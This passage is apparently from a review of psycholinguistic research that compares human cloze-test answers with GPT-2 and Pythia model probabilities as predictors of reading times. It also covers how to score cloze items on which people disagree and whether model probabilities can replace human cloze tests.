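The low resolution of cloze data matters if reading time depends on the logarithm of probability. The difference between 0.05 and 0.1 should then have the same effect as the difference between 0.5 and 1, as the review *Prediction in reading* explains. If reading time instead depends on probability itself, small differences between unlikely words hardly matter. Shain and colleagues analysed more than 2.2 million reading-time measurements from six datasets and found that the logarithm fitted best. In Provo, the only one of these datasets with cloze answers for every word, GPT-2 predicted two eye-tracking measures significantly better than cloze data did.

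Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, compared how well GPT-2's surprisal and cloze data predict reading times. They used four English datasets with six measures of reading time: two from self-paced reading, where people reveal the text one word at a time, and four from eye tracking. Their statistical models already accounted for factors such as word length and frequency. Adding GPT-2's surprisal to the cloze data improved the predictions for all four eye-tracking measures, but adding the cloze data to GPT-2's surprisal did not. The two self-paced measures showed no significant difference.

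They then altered GPT-2's probabilities to remove three possible advantages, one at a time.

| Possible advantage | Change to GPT-2's probabilities |
|---|---|
| Finer resolution | Sample as many words as there are human answers, and count them |
| Separate scores for words with similar meanings | Sort the vocabulary into 80 groups and use the total probability of a word's group |
| Separate scores for rare words | Give all tokens below 10 occurrences per million words the same small probability |

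Each change made the reading-time predictions significantly worse. With the first change, GPT-2 no longer did better than the cloze data, and on Provo the cloze data improved on GPT-2's predictions. This result is the strongest of the three because the first change copies how a cloze test works. The other two changes discard information that could be useful to any predictor, so they show less clearly what the human data lack. The three explanations overlap, since a small sample misses most rare words.

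The result suggests that cloze tests with more people would predict reading times better, but Nair and Oh did not collect the extra answers needed to test this.

### Larger models match cloze answers better but reading times worse

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, tested Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on the same 3,085 sentences. Larger models generally ranked people's answers more accurately. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on text with duplicate documents removed matched people's answers best. Its probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.49, but averaged only about 0.25 for words that three-quarters of people wrote.

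Jacobs and Grobol also rescaled the model's probabilities so that the human answers for each sentence added up to 1. This removes words such as "new" that no one wrote, but the model still gave most human answers too little probability. The difference in the task therefore can't explain the whole gap.

Model size had little effect on similarity of meaning. For each word, the researchers compared its 20 nearest neighbours among the human answers with its 20 nearest among the model's predictions. The average overlap was 48.7 percent for the 70-million-parameter model and 49.8 percent for the largest, both equivalent to sharing about 13 of the 20 neighbours.

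Model size has the opposite effect on how well models predict reading times. Shain and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 predicted them better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that writing a missing word depends more on meaning, while reading depends more on which words commonly occur together. In support, they found that larger Pythia models followed counts of five-word sequences less closely, with the correlation falling from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 for the largest. Jacobs and Grobol did not measure reading times, so their explanation combines results from different experiments.

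These comparisons mostly use small or old base models. The newest model tested, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so the gap could be larger or smaller for current systems.

### Scoring items on which people disagree

If the answer key for the bee sentence contains only "hive", 57 percent of the people are marked wrong. A model whose probabilities matched the human shares exactly would be marked right 43 percent of the time if it sampled its answer, and every time if it used greedy decoding. Neither score would show that its probabilities matched the human shares, and a model that always wrote "hive" would also get a perfect score.

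Measuring calibration against a single correct word can also mislead. Ilia and Aziz used the original word in each Provo passage as the correct answer and found an expected calibration error of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for people. GPT-2 therefore appears better calibrated than people, even though it failed to reproduce their answers.

One solution is to keep only items on which people agree, as LAMBADA's human filtering tried to do. Another is to use all the human answers as the key and average the model's log probabilities over them:

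score = sum over words *w* of *p*(*w*) × log *q*(*w*)

Here *p* is the share of people who wrote the word and *q* is the model's probability for it. The score is highest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. Groot and colleagues trained GPT-2 to maximize this score. For a model that returns only text, the evaluator can sample answers and calculate how far their frequencies are from the human shares.

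A model that predicts reading times well may still not match people's cloze answers. On the Provo corpus, GPT-2 predicted reading times better than cloze answers did, but the words it generated differed from people's answers much more than people's answers differed from each other.

### Whether models can replace cloze tests

The arguments for replacing cloze tests with model probabilities are cost, precision and fit to reading times. Paying 105 people to complete the 3,085 English sentences would cost about $4,900 at 75 cents per list of 50 sentences, and their answers would cover only one position in each sentence. Shain and colleagues also used reading times for an entire novel, for which collecting answers at every word would have been impractical. A model can score every word in the novel, including words that no one would give as a cloze answer.

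Cloze answers are also an imperfect record of what readers expect, because people have time to think and must choose a single word. Jacobs and colleagues cite Smith and Levy (2011), who found in *Cloze but no cigar* that people's answers were more concrete and familiar than the words predicted from counts of web text.

The argument for keeping cloze tests is that they record what people actually write. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that models cannot replace this process. Nair and Oh add that a model may predict reading times for reasons unrelated to human prediction, since it has trained on far more text than anyone could read and has perfect access to the earlier words. Choosing cloze or model probabilities can also change a study's conclusion. An earlier study used cloze probabilities and concluded that reading time depends on probability itself. When Shain and colleagues reanalysed its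 data with GPT-2, the results favoured the logarithm of probability instead.

For now, model probabilities are more practical than people's cloze answers for predicting reading times, especially for rare words. Checking whether a model writes what people write still requires people's answers. Nair and Oh recommend improving the human tests by collecting more answers and limiting response time.
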